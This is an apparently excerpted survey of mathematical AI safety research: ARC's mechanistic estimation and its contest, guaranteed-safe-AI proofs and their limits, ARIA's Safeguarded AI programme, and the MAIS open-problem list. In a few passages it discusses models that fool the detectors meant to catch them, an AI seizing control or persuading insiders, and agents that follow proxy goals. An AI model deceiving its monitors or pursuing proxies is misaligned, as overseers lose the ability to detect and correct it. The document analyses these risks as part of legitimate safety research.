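ARC began with problems that involve no training, so there is nothing learned to explain. One is to estimate the probability that a random direction lies on the positive side of all of several randomly chosen planes, which is the same as estimating how often a random one-layer network outputs only zeros. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for this problem and several others, including estimating the fraction of possible assignments that satisfy a random logical formula.

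The most developed result concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a basic type of neural network. Each layer multiplies a list of n numbers by a table of weights, then applies a simple function to each result, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a particular network with random weights over normally distributed inputs, without running the network.

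A single unit shows why this is possible. If the input to a ReLU follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The formula gives this immediately, while an estimate from ten thousand samples would typically be off by about 0.006. In a whole network, the numbers in later layers only roughly follow bell curves, and they depend on one another. The algorithm therefore summarizes each layer's distribution with cumulants. First-order cumulants are the means, second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm starts from the known cumulants of the input, computes each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's, and reads off the means at the end.

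Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers, the basic version matches sampling, apart from constant factors. A faster version does better than sampling when the required error is small enough. For a network n units wide, it reaches an average squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². At a width of 256, the faster version would in principle need 256 times less computation than sampling, though the constant factors get worse as layers are added. The proofs cover polynomial activation functions, which don't include ReLU, but the experiments with ReLU behaved as predicted.

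For networks 256 units wide, the gain over sampling depended heavily on depth:

| Hidden layers | Best versions of the algorithm compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once the algorithm tracks fourth-order cumulants |

The results for rare events matter most for safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of a four-layer network so that it output 1 only when a value exceeded a high threshold, and estimated how often this happened. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error under 30 percent. It remained more accurate than the alternatives down to probabilities of nearly one in 57 million. A set of 5,695 samples would almost never include such an event, and for events rarer than one in 5,695, sampling is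 less accurate on average than guessing zero.

These gains are impressive, but they are for untrained networks. When Wu and colleagues used the estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked slightly less well than ordinary training, possibly because the guarantees stop applying once the weights are no longer random. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), Jacob Hilton of ARC compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and the inductive step, which he expects to be much harder, would carry the method through each stage of training.

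ARC has started on this with networks that have one very wide hidden layer and in which only the last set of weights has been trained. Tracking low-order cumulants isn't enough for these networks, because training may have put the important information in the high-order cumulants. By late 2025 ARC could supply the missing information as part of the explanation, but was still looking for an efficient way to combine all the information.

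In December 2026 ARC reported a counterexample to its stronger conjecture, that mechanistic estimators could always do slightly better than sampling, by a margin that grows with the logarithm of the amount of computation. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) defines this using the total of the squared errors as the budget grows. The squared error from N samples is proportional to 1/N, so the total for sampling grows without limit, as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. The conjecture was that a mechanistic estimator could always keep the total finite. ARC found estimators that do so for several problems, but an internal OpenAI model, working in a collaboration between the two organisations, found the counterexample and proved that it was one. The result does not refute the original principle, which requires only that mechanistic estimators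 match sampling.

### The contest

ARC knew its methods broke down in deep networks and was confident someone could improve them. In late May 2026 it opened the warm-up round of the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a company that hosts programming contests. Contestants write a program that reads the weights of a random MLP and estimates the average output of each unit in the final layer, within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. They may use any method, including sampling, but ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* predicts that the best possible algorithms will avoid sampling entirely. It encourages contestants to use language models, because ARC also wanted to see how far AI systems could get on a well-defined problem from its own research.

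So far the prediction has not come true. The networks in Phase 1 were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods tended to be variations on sampling.

*A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of the published solutions that one contestant compiled with the help of a language model, reports that methods based on cumulants were no longer competitive at this depth. A version that tracked only the first two orders had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. Tracking third-order cumulants improved accuracy by a factor of 46 with 4 layers but by only 1.3 with 32, where the method also became unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes. Each layer adds a small error to the estimated means, and later layers don't remove it.

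Analytic methods were more useful as an aid to sampling. The published solutions generally used them to decide how to allocate samples or how to correct the resulting estimates. One team, for example, calculated the average activity in the sixth layer analytically, compared it with the average in their sample, and corrected the final estimate for the difference, which cut the squared error by a factor of about 2.4.

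However, the survey leaves out the most interesting entries. The leading entrants on the public scoreboard had errors roughly a hundred times smaller than those of the best published solution, and none had explained their methods. They may have found a new technique, or their advantage may shrink when the organisers rerun the programs on fresh networks. Those reruns were still in progress when Phase 2 began.

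For Phase 2, which closed to entries on 17 October, the organisers made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep to give cumulant methods a better chance. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their algorithm's error depends on the number of layers divided by the width. That ratio was 1/8 in Phase 1 and is 1/64 in Phase 2, the same as in the four-layer networks where ARC's methods beat sampling by a factor of 10 to 100. Phase 2 is therefore a fair test of ARC's theory, but success there would not change the result of Phase 1. It is still unknown whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as networks get deeper, even when their weights are random. The principle implies that some method can, and a contest in which nobody finds one is only weak evidence against the principle.

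Because the contest poses an exact question, anyone can measure a program's error, but the lowest error need not come from the kind of understanding ARC wants. ARC therefore offers separate prizes for algorithmic ideas. It states in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or on opaque code optimised by language models. ARC awards these prizes at its discretion because there is no formal test for whether a method is mechanistic.

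### What the plan still needs

In his June 2026 post, Winer listed what ARC would need in order to align a powerful model this way. The plan is to watch a model's training, turn the structure that appears into advice for an estimator, use the estimator to predict how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model until the prediction is low enough. He was frank about how much was missing:

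| Ingredient | State in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators for many kinds of computation | Several working examples, mostly for random networks and similar problems |
| Tools that identify structure during training and turn it into advice | No non-trivial problem fully understood |
| A way to handle real-world inputs | Very little concrete work, but some well-defined questions |
| "Something to align to" | Neglected |
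| Mechanistic anomaly detection (optional) | No well-defined conjecture |

ARC's best guess is that advice should be structured as a compressed description. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a string of random numbers are in principle enough to reproduce the network. But rerunning the training takes a very long time, so a useful explanation might need a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. Winer calls these thoughts half-baked and says continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

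Nobody can deduce from a network's weights what inputs it will receive in the real world, such as how often people will ask for help with homework, so Winer accepts that developers will have to learn this by sampling. For instance, if they know that inputs follow a bell curve but don't know its mean, they can estimate the mean from examples and then calculate the network's average output mechanistically. He thinks sampling inputs is safe because, unless someone has tampered with the data, nothing has shaped them to fool us, whereas training may have shaped the model that way.

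David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, wrote a series of posts in 2025 about the obstacles the plan faces in finding explanations, detecting anomalies and estimating low probabilities. ARC presented the series on its own blog, and Winer replied a year later that it predated much of what ARC now considers central. That is true of low probabilities, where ARC has since produced theorems and working algorithms, but much less true of the other two topics. ARC can now say exactly what an explanation should achieve, except that the word "mechanistic" still has no exact definition, but it can't yet find explanations for trained networks of any realistic kind. Its work on anomaly detection is mostly on hold.

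The lack of progress on anomaly detection matters because that was the part of the plan meant to deal with the tampered camera. An estimator predicts how often the detector C will go off. If a model can fool C, the estimator may correctly predict that C will almost never go off, and training against that prediction would not stop the deception. *Competing with sampling* acknowledges this problem and leaves it to anomaly detection. Winer lists anomaly detection as optional, but without it some other part of the plan would have to tell a real diamond from a photograph.

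That job would fall to "something to align to", by which Winer means a mathematically well-defined function that scores a model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world, for goodness. The function could be far too slow to use in practice, as long as an estimator could reason about it. He notes that people have failed for a very long time to reduce morality to a short list of exact rules. The approach he finds most plausible is an AI that helps its user stay safe and learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's later judgement. The AI must not influence that judgement in its own favour. Winer regards telling apart making the world good and making the user think it is good as a technical problem that ARC's tools would have to solve. He calls this the most neglected part of the agenda and expects that ARC won't be able to test any solution for years.

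## Proofs of safety relative to a model of the world

ARC hopes to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, without proving that the estimate is right, but other researchers want the proof. Aircraft makers and nuclear plant builders must show in advance that their products are safe enough. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers of powerful AI should meet a standard at least as strict. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that a better theory of structures later brought failures below 0.4 percent per decade.

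They use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for designs that combine three parts, each of which can be weak or ambitious:

| Part | What it does | A weak version | A very ambitious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes the possible effects of each action | A neural network trained to simulate the environment | A model proved to agree with the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | A panel of people who judge by intuition | A formal account of everything people might want |
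| Verifier | Shows how far the system meets the specification within the model | A few improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read |

A world model M takes the state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because some things, such as what a particular person will do, have no known probability. Kosoy's credal sets have the same purpose. For a system A and a specification S, the theorem has the form:

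For every probability distribution P that M allows, P(A violates S) ≤ p.

The bound p should come from a public decision about how much risk is acceptable. Nobody has to understand how A works, and an untrusted AI can search for the proof, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it.

The specification is harder to supply. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) gives the example of requiring a probability below one in 10,000 that the AI harms anyone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. An AI that does nothing always passes, so developers must also require it to do its job. Someone must also define "harmed". Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than some default and another action would have left them better off. A doctor who halves a patient's pain when a better treatment was available has then harmed the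 patient if the default is no pain, but not if the default is no treatment.

Unlike a reward function that keeps increasing with better performance, a specification of this kind can be fully satisfied, after which the system has no reason to optimize further. This helps with the problem of proxies but does not remove it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a capable planner may still find harmful plans that satisfy an inaccurate specification.

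### A valid proof and an overflowing tank

Suppose an AI controls the pump that fills a 100-litre tank, and the specification is that the tank never overflows. In the model, the pump adds up to 10 litres a minute, the drain removes between 2 and 5, and a sensor always shows the true level. Once a minute, a small safety program reads the sensor. It lets the AI choose the pump's speed if the level is 90 litres or less, and otherwise turns the pump off.

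The proof is by induction. If the level is at most 90 at the start of a minute, it is at most 90 + 10 − 2 = 98 at the end. If it is above 90, the pump is off and the level falls. A tank that starts with 98 litres or less therefore never ends a minute with more than 98, and it cannot overflow within a minute either, since the level never exceeds 90 + 10 = 100. This holds forever and for any AI, however clever or hostile, so p is zero.

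Suppose the sensor sticks when the tank holds 60 litres. The AI keeps pumping at full speed, the drain removes 2 litres a minute, and the tank is full after five minutes. Every step of the proof is still correct, but the theorem is about a tank whose sensor never sticks, and the bridging claim that the real tank has such a sensor was false.

Engineers can add the fault to the model. If the sensor has a one in 10,000 chance of sticking each day, and they count every such fault as an overflow, the bound on the probability of an overflow within a year rises from zero to 1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵, or about 3.6 percent. This bound is more realistic, but someone has to think of the fault and measure how often it happens.

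Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system while it runs and handing control to a simple backup if events stop fitting the model. With the pump at full speed, the reading should rise by 5 to 8 litres a minute. A stuck sensor shows no rise, so a monitor could turn the pump off after one minute, when the tank holds at most 68 litres. But the monitor could miss a sensor that reads 30 percent low. If the true level rises by 8 litres a minute, the reading rises by 5.6, which is within the model's range, and the tank is full when the reading is only 70 litres.

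Another approach is to put a number on everything the model might have left out. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved to satisfy its specification for n steps will really do so with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million per minute, the guaranteed probability of safety over a year is only 59 percent. Guaranteeing 99.9 percent requires ε to be about one in 525 million. These figures are conservative, since many errors in a model do no harm. However, ε can't come from the proof, because it measures how far the proof's assumptions can be trusted.

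### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics say that the verifier is impossible because the behaviour of programs is undecidable. They start from Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program halts on that input. If one could, someone could use it to write a program D that takes a program's code and halts if and only if that program doesn't halt when given its own code. Given its own code, D would then halt if and only if it did not halt, which is a contradiction.

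Rice's theorem extends this to almost everything one might want to know about what programs do. A behavioural property is one that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, including whether it gives any. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem states that for any non-trivial behavioural property, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property. It follows from the halting result in four steps:

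1. Let N be a program that runs forever on every input. Assume N lacks the property. (If N has it, use the opposite property, since deciding one decides the other.)
2. Choose a program Y that has the property.
3. For any program Q and input q, write a new program R. Given an input x, R first runs Q on q, ignores the result, and then runs Y on x.
4. If Q halts on q, R behaves exactly like Y and has the property. If not, R never reaches Y, behaves like N, and lacks the property.

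Anyone who could decide whether R has the property could therefore decide whether Q halts on q, which is impossible.

"Never orders the dam to open" is a non-trivial behavioural property, so by Rice's theorem no verifier can correctly decide for every program whether it might give that order. But the theorem does not identify any particular program that people can't verify. A verifier that never accepts an unsafe program is also still possible, as long as it can return "don't know" when it finds no proof, even for some safe programs.

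Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, gives the usual reply that nobody needs to verify general software if designers build systems that can be verified. The tank's safety program, for example, can give the AI one second to choose a speed, use zero if no answer arrives, and cap the answer at 10. By Rice's theorem, no general method can determine what speed an arbitrary AI program will choose, but the proof about the tank doesn't depend on that choice.

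The difficulty with a fixed neural network is the amount of computation required, so undecidability is the wrong description here too. The network takes inputs of limited size and always finishes, so in principle one could run it on every input, but 300 bits of input give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

Omohundro's reply restricts developers to systems for which someone can find a proof. This restriction works well when a simple check on the output is enough to prevent harm. An assistant's advice has no obvious check of this sort, because whether it is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next.

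### Stronger claims of impossibility

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that five mathematical "pillars" make it impossible to guarantee that highly capable AI is safe. One of them concerns how much computation it takes to verify safety. For any logical formula with m yes-or-no variables, Yao constructs a policy that acts safely on an input exactly when the formula is true for it. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ inputs. Checking this for arbitrary formulas is coNP-complete, so a fast general method would also give fast methods for every other problem in coNP, which most experts believe is impossible.

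This part of the argument is sound, but like Rice's theorem it concerns a verifier that must handle every policy. Yao replies that worst cases matter because a capable AI will seek out inputs where things go wrong. That is a reason to prove one policy safe on every input, but developers don't need a method that works for every policy, since they can choose a policy they know how to verify and reject the others.

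Yao also claims that the barrier applies when people tolerate a small error rate, such as one in a billion, as long as the system is complex enough, but the proof does not show this. A false formula might fail on just one input, so the proof covers only tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of variables. That limit is already less than one in a billion for 30 variables, and less than one in 10³⁰ for 100. So the proof stops covering any fixed tolerance once the system is complex enough. If developers can draw test inputs that represent real use, three billion random tests without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion.

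Yao's geometric argument is that safe networks have measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume in the space of possible weights. Yao defines a safety margin that changes continuously with the weights, and argues that an arbitrarily small change can push any safe network below the required margin. This is true only of networks whose margin exactly equals the required one. Suppose the required margin is 1, a network has a margin of 3, and moving the weights by a distance d changes the margin by at most 2d. Every network within distance 1 is then safe, and these networks fill a ball with positive volume. In Yao's experiment, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372 percent) met a safety threshold. If safe policies took up no volume, a random sample would almost certainly contain none.

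Two further theorems, one about learning from finite data and one about training paths, assume that the safe set is this thin, so they don't show that ordinary safe sets are unreachable.

Another argument is based on how rare safe functions are. There are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, functions that answer yes or no to each of the 1,024 ten-bit inputs. Yao assumes that exactly one of these functions is safe. But if only three inputs are dangerous and either answer is acceptable for the rest, one function in eight is safe. Rarity is also a poor measure of how hard a function is to program. For example, a beginner can program the function that correctly identifies the prime numbers below 1,024, even though it is only one of the 10³⁰⁸.

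The remaining pillars depend heavily on assumptions about the world. One is that safety consists largely of arbitrary rules that no network has room to store. Another is that training for capability smooths over the exceptions that safety requires. Either might be true of some systems, but that has to be tested by experiment. A further claim is that a learner needs more than a million independent examples to learn about a one-in-a-million disaster. This is reasonable if the learner has only examples to learn from. Advocates of guaranteed safety want a world model partly because it could be used to reason about disasters that haven't happened, as engineers do with dam failures.

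### Can a proof cover the physical world?

Andrew Dickson raises more practical objections to guaranteed safety. He argues that nobody will obtain strong proofs about what AI systems do in the physical world, and that we can expect at most guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. Chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules, and the threats people fear most are the hardest to model. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require representing everything it might do inside a human body. Engineers estimate how often bridges and drones fail, but mostly from past failures, and Dickson does not consider such an estimate a guarantee. He also doubts that AI will make formal verification much easier before it is too late.

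Omohundro answers that physicists already know the laws governing everything in ordinary life, and that engineers have precise models based on them. A proof also doesn't have to simulate every future event. For an ideal spring with stiffness k and total energy E, conservation of energy implies that the displacement can never exceed √(2E/k), however long the spring moves.

Critics reply that knowing the basic laws is very different from having a usable model. Nobody uses particle physics alone to work out how water freezes under pressure. Scientists use experiments to help choose approximations, which then become assumptions in any proof. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this, noting that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

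Omohundro's other example is the world's five million bridges, which engineers build according to known rules and rightly trust for decades. If someone wrote those rules in a proof assistant, anyone could check, without trusting the AI, that its bridge design followed them. One critic objected that the rules work because the people applying them want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to fall could obey every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out.

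Omohundro agrees that present engineering practice would not withstand powerful adversaries, and wants proofs that cover everything an adversary of a specified kind could do. But that specification is also a model, and it can be incomplete. He gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program repeatedly accesses certain memory cells until bits in neighbouring cells flip, which can expose secret keys. A proof that assumes memory keeps whatever was written to it does not protect against this attack.

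For DNA, Omohundro proposes a much narrower proof that a synthesis machine would make only sequences signed by an authorised body and would erase its own keys if anyone tampered with it. This proof requires no biology, but the people who sign the sequences still have to decide which are safe. Such a machine would be very useful, but Dickson's point about biology would still hold.

The two sides also disagree about how much certainty is needed. Defenders point out that guaranteed safety allows p to be greater than zero. Dickson replies that a machine with a 1 percent chance of making a dangerous pathogen is little comfort, and that adversaries will look for whatever the bound allows.

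Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a model can include its own uncertainty. Second, an AI that can carry out a complicated plan to seize control would have to predict the world well, so good models must be possible. Third, every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit.

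The drawback of the first answer is that a model that allows for more possibilities supports fewer proofs. If pedestrians may jump into the road at any moment, nobody can prove that a moving car will never hit one. The second shows that predictive models can exist, but not that people could read and audit them. An attacker also only has to predict that one plan will work, whereas the verifier's model must cover every plan that might work. The third is right, but a real-world trial can reveal an event nobody had thought of, which a proof within a model cannot do.

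One commenter in the debate with Omohundro distinguished between proving that a program resists attack and proving that it doesn't threaten anything else. The first proof is hard but within reach of known methods, and it requires a description of the program and the inputs it can receive. To prove that the program is no threat, programmers would also need to describe everything it might affect, including undiscovered flaws in other people's software.

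### How ARIA changed its programme

The largest test of these ideas, the *Safeguarded AI* programme, has moved towards the easier kind of proof. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the programme with £59 million. In his first thesis for it, Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper". AI models of roughly human ability would help experts write a world model and a specification, and people would audit every change. Developers would then train a possibly much stronger AI until another AI model could prove that the stronger one met the specification. They would deploy the stronger AI only if a simple checker accepted the proof.

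The aim was to show this working in at least one narrow area, such as balancing an electricity grid, where it had to beat existing methods on both performance and robustness. Dalrymple hoped that success would change the incentives of governments and companies. He roughly calculated that they might agree to use superhuman AI only inside such safeguards if doing so could end the period of greatest danger within 15 years and gave them more than 5 percent of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

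In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have funded a dedicated machine learning team. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the abilities the team was meant to develop. He wanted to spend more on tools those models could use. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between pieces of critical infrastructure.

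Version 2 of the thesis followed in May 2026, under a new programme director, Nora Ammann. In *Safeguarded AI*, she reports that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning into tools. She adds, as a second reason for the change, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme therefore tries to make society more resilient instead.

| | First thesis (2024) | Version 2 (May 2026) |
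|---|---|---|
| Main thing to prove | An AI system stays within a risk limit in a model of its surroundings | Software, hardware and other things AI produces meet their specifications |
| First applications | Candidates included energy grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks | Cybersecurity |
| Source of AI ability | A dedicated team adapts frontier models | General-purpose models use open-source tools |
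| Route to lower risk | Governments and companies agree to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers | Critical systems become harder to attack |

In cybersecurity, the targets include cryptographic libraries, operating-system kernels and compilers. Ammann chose this field because AI is making attacks more dangerous and there is already evidence that verification works. In an earlier project run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, formally verified components on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, held up under sustained attack by testers. Those proofs took a great deal of human effort, which AI could greatly reduce.

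Ammann still wants to move on to hardware, then to medical devices, transport and energy, where a proof might cover a neural controller together with its monitor and backup. ARIA already funds a team that has built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains after interviewing more than 80 people in the industry. For climate science and epidemiology, where even the causes are uncertain, Ammann suggests the goal may have to change from proving a model correct to proving it consistent.

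The new programme's questions are better posed. For example, whether a firewall ever forwards a forbidden packet is an exact question about a program, and the main bridging claims needed concern the hardware and the list of forbidden packets. But one can answer this question without learning anything about the aims of the AI that wrote the firewall. A verified network would limit what a hostile AI could break into, but the AI could still persuade someone inside to help.

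The programme also depends on alignment to some extent. A proof checker can reject a false proof from an untrustworthy AI, but AI systems will also help write the models and specifications, and no checker can detect whether these omit something. Ammann lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. She expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will mainly have to audit the specifications and assumptions.

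## Exact problem lists and machine provers

If AI systems take over the search for proofs, people will still have to give them statements to prove. Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, has tried to collect some for AI safety. He finished a survey in September 2026 and set up MAIS, a public repository of open problems, to accompany it. Each part of the survey ends with problems that a mathematician with no experience of AI safety could start on.

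Levine wants AI systems to be legible (people can understand how they represent things), steerable (simple interventions change their behaviour predictably) and cooperative (their dealings with people and with each other turn out well for humanity). He thinks mathematicians could define and measure these properties with great effort, but notes that many safety researchers feel they leave out something essential. His eight numbered problems are much narrower:

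| Problem | Question |
|---|---|
| MAIS-01 | In Löb's theorem, how long might the shortest proof of the conclusion be, given the length of a proof of the hypothesis? |
| MAIS-02 | How many experiments recover an agent's world model if each shows only one sampled action? |
| MAIS-03 | When does a standard tool for finding the concepts in a network recover the real ones, and when does it merge concepts that tend to occur together? |
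| MAIS-04 | How much performance does a network lose if it has to keep its concepts easy to tell apart? |
| MAIS-05 | When a network learns the multiplication table of a finite group, which of the group's basic components does it use, and with what probability? |
| MAIS-06 | Do the simplest networks for clock arithmetic have a structure that people can read? |
| MAIS-07 | As a simple network learns in stages, does a measure of its complexity rise at each stage? |
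| MAIS-08 | How often does a trained agent follow a proxy instead of the intended goal? |

### A list that AI systems wrote and checked

Levine wrote few of these problems from scratch. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 produced about 200 pages of open problems in one night while he slept. He then asked an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check whether each problem was really open, was well-posed, and had any plausible relevance to AI safety. The problems that passed became the starting point for the repository.

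A model can check whether a problem is open by searching the literature, and whether it is well posed by looking for undefined terms. Relevance is harder to check because it depends on a bridging claim, and "plausible" is a low standard for such a claim. But the audit was thorough enough that Sol, while checking MAIS-01, found the gap in Critch's proof of a bounded version of Löb's theorem and suggested a repair. The proof is part of Critch's (2016) work on FairBots with limited proof searches, and a logic journal had published it in 2019.

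Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis on 28 July, and other researchers have proved a version in Lean, though for a proof system designed for the purpose. One task in MAIS-01 is to show that a standard system meets the theorem's conditions, so that the theorem applies to it. This would give an explicit number of symbols such that two FairBots cooperate if they search all proofs up to that length.

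Mario Brčić maintains a companion collection, the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, which contains machine-checked Lean proofs of results relevant to AI safety and verdicts on proposed solutions to MAIS problems.

### Will the agent go for the coin?

For MAIS-08, Levine reduces the video game with the misplaced coin to one dimension. A small two-layer network learns by gradient descent to imitate perfect play. In most training episodes the coin is at the right-hand end, so "move right" and "go to the coin" lead to the same moves. In the remaining fraction ε, its position is random. After training, the agent is put in a state where the two rules lead to different moves. Levine asks for the probability that it follows the proxy and moves right, given ε, the width of the network and the way it receives its input. The probability is over the network's random starting weights.

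For linear policies, there is a theorem that the outcome depends on the input encoding and not on the starting weights. Suppose the agent and coin are in a row of ten cells, and d is the number of cells from the agent to the coin, negative if the coin is on the left. The policy takes the input (d, 1), calculates w₁d + w₂, and moves right if the result is positive. If the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, d ranges only from 1 to 9, and moving right is always correct. Long training then brings the weights into the same proportions as the training input closest to zero, which is (1, 1). If the coin is then placed five cells to the left, the policy calculates −5 + 1 = −4, up to a positive factor, and moves left to the coin.

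Now suppose the programmer gives the distance as a fraction of the track, so that one cell is 0.1. The closest training input becomes (0.1, 1). With the coin five cells to the left, the policy calculates 0.1 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0.95 and moves right, away from the coin. The training episodes and the learning method have not changed. Adding a few episodes with the coin just to the agent's left would fix this, because the policy could fit them only by following the coin.

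In a network, the starting weights can matter too. Suppose the only input is d and there are two hidden ReLU units, one that responds when the coin is on the right and one when it is on the left. If the coin is always on the right in training, the second unit never responds, so its weights never change. When the coin appears on the left, only the second unit responds, and its random starting weight determines which way the agent goes. A linear policy with the same input would always go to the coin.

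Few cases are this simple. Levine reports that very wide networks follow the linear result under certain assumptions, but that the problem is open for networks of any fixed width, even with two units and ε = 0. The problem is also not quite well-posed, because to "determine the probability" could mean finding a formula, an approximation, or a faster method than training many networks and counting. People might disagree about whether a complicated integral counts as an answer.

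A good answer would let researchers predict this kind of failure, which they now observe only after it happens. It might show how varied the training data must be to make an agent unlikely to learn the proxy. A test like the one Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose could catch the agent moving away from the coin, but only if someone thought to put the coin on the left.

Developers would have the same difficulty applying the formula to a deployed model. MAIS-08 specifies both the goal and the proxy, but nobody has a list of all the proxies that fit a language model's training. The formula also requires the input encoding, which the developers would have to find out, because each layer of a deep network receives an encoding that earlier layers have learned.

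### Which solution does learning prefer?

A large network has a vast number of weight settings that fit its training data perfectly but produce different outputs on other inputs. Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, describes which of these settings an ideal Bayesian learner eventually assigns the most probability to. Such a learner starts with a probability for every setting and updates them all on each example.

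The preference depends on how many nearby settings fit almost as well. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and its error is a² + b². The settings with error below one in a million fill a disc with an area of about 0.000003. Suppose instead that the error is a²b², as happens when the model multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct output is always zero. The error is then zero whenever either weight is zero, so the settings with error below one in a million form a cross. Its area is about 0.03, roughly 10,000 times larger than the disc's.

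In general, the volume of settings with error below t shrinks roughly like t to the power λ as t gets smaller, where λ is called the learning coefficient. It is 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the cross, whose volume also has a logarithmic factor. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2, but neural networks have so many redundant weights that it is often much lower.

Watanabe proved that after n examples, the average error of the learner's predictions is about λ/n. The probability the learner gives to a region of perfect solutions is roughly proportional to n to the power −λ. If the coefficient λ is 20 in one region and 22 in another, 1,000 examples shift the odds towards the first by a factor of about a million. The theory therefore makes precise the idea that learning favours simple solutions, where "simple" means having a small λ.

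Researchers can estimate λ near the solution that training reached. They sample similar weight settings and measure how much worse those settings perform. As a network trains, these estimates sometimes jump as new internal structure forms. Levine reports that the research group Timaeus has used related measurements to find tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with about a billion weights.

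### Does the simplest network have a readable structure?

MAIS-06 is about whether solutions that are simple in this sense are also easy to understand. The task is to add two numbers, a and b, and find the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 5, for example, 3 and 4 give 2. The network must output p numbers, with a 1 in the position of the right answer and 0 everywhere else. Each hidden neuron looks up one number for a and another for b, adds them, and squares the result.

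One way to do this uses waves. For p = 5, give each possible answer c the score

(1 + 2 cos(72° × (a + b − c)) + 2 cos(144° × (a + b − c))) / 5.

If c is right, both cosines are 1 and the score is 5/5 = 1. Otherwise, one cosine is about 0.309 and the other about −0.809, so the score is 0. Neurons that square their input can produce these waves because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and any product uv equals ((u + v)² − (u − v)²)/4. People who have taken apart networks trained on clock arithmetic have found essentially this method.

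In solutions of this type, the numbers that each useful neuron looks up form a wave of a single frequency. Levine asks mathematicians to prove or refute that, within a region of weight settings around one such solution, all perfect solutions with the smallest learning coefficient also have this form. The first interesting case is p = 5 with nine neurons. The question is well-posed, and a counterexample would be one explicit set of weights with a calculation of its coefficient.

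A proof would show that, for this family of networks, geometric simplicity guarantees a mechanism people can read from the weights, while a counterexample would be a solution that is among the simplest by this measure but lacks such a mechanism. Neither result would establish what gradient descent does, because Watanabe's theory covers Bayesian learners. With MAIS-07, Levine hopes to start connecting gradient descent to Bayesian learning in networks simple enough that every step of training has an exact formula.

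MAIS-06 is also less relevant to safety than it might seem. The network trains on every possible sum, so all perfect solutions give the same output for every input and differ only in how they work. Developers worry most about models that behave the same in training but differently elsewhere. As Levine says, the theory doesn't imply that the favoured solution does what people intended instead of following a shortcut. In clock arithmetic, mathematicians also knew about waves before they looked for them, whereas nobody knows what a readable account of a language model would contain.

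There seem to be no published solutions to MAIS-06 or MAIS-08 as of early December 2026, but a related problem has been solved. In experiments on two-layer networks, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) found that every neuron settled on a single frequency. The related problem, from the MAIS project, was to prove or refute that a lone ReLU neuron, if active at the start, settles on a single frequency with probability 1. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) refuted this for every prime p ≥ 5.

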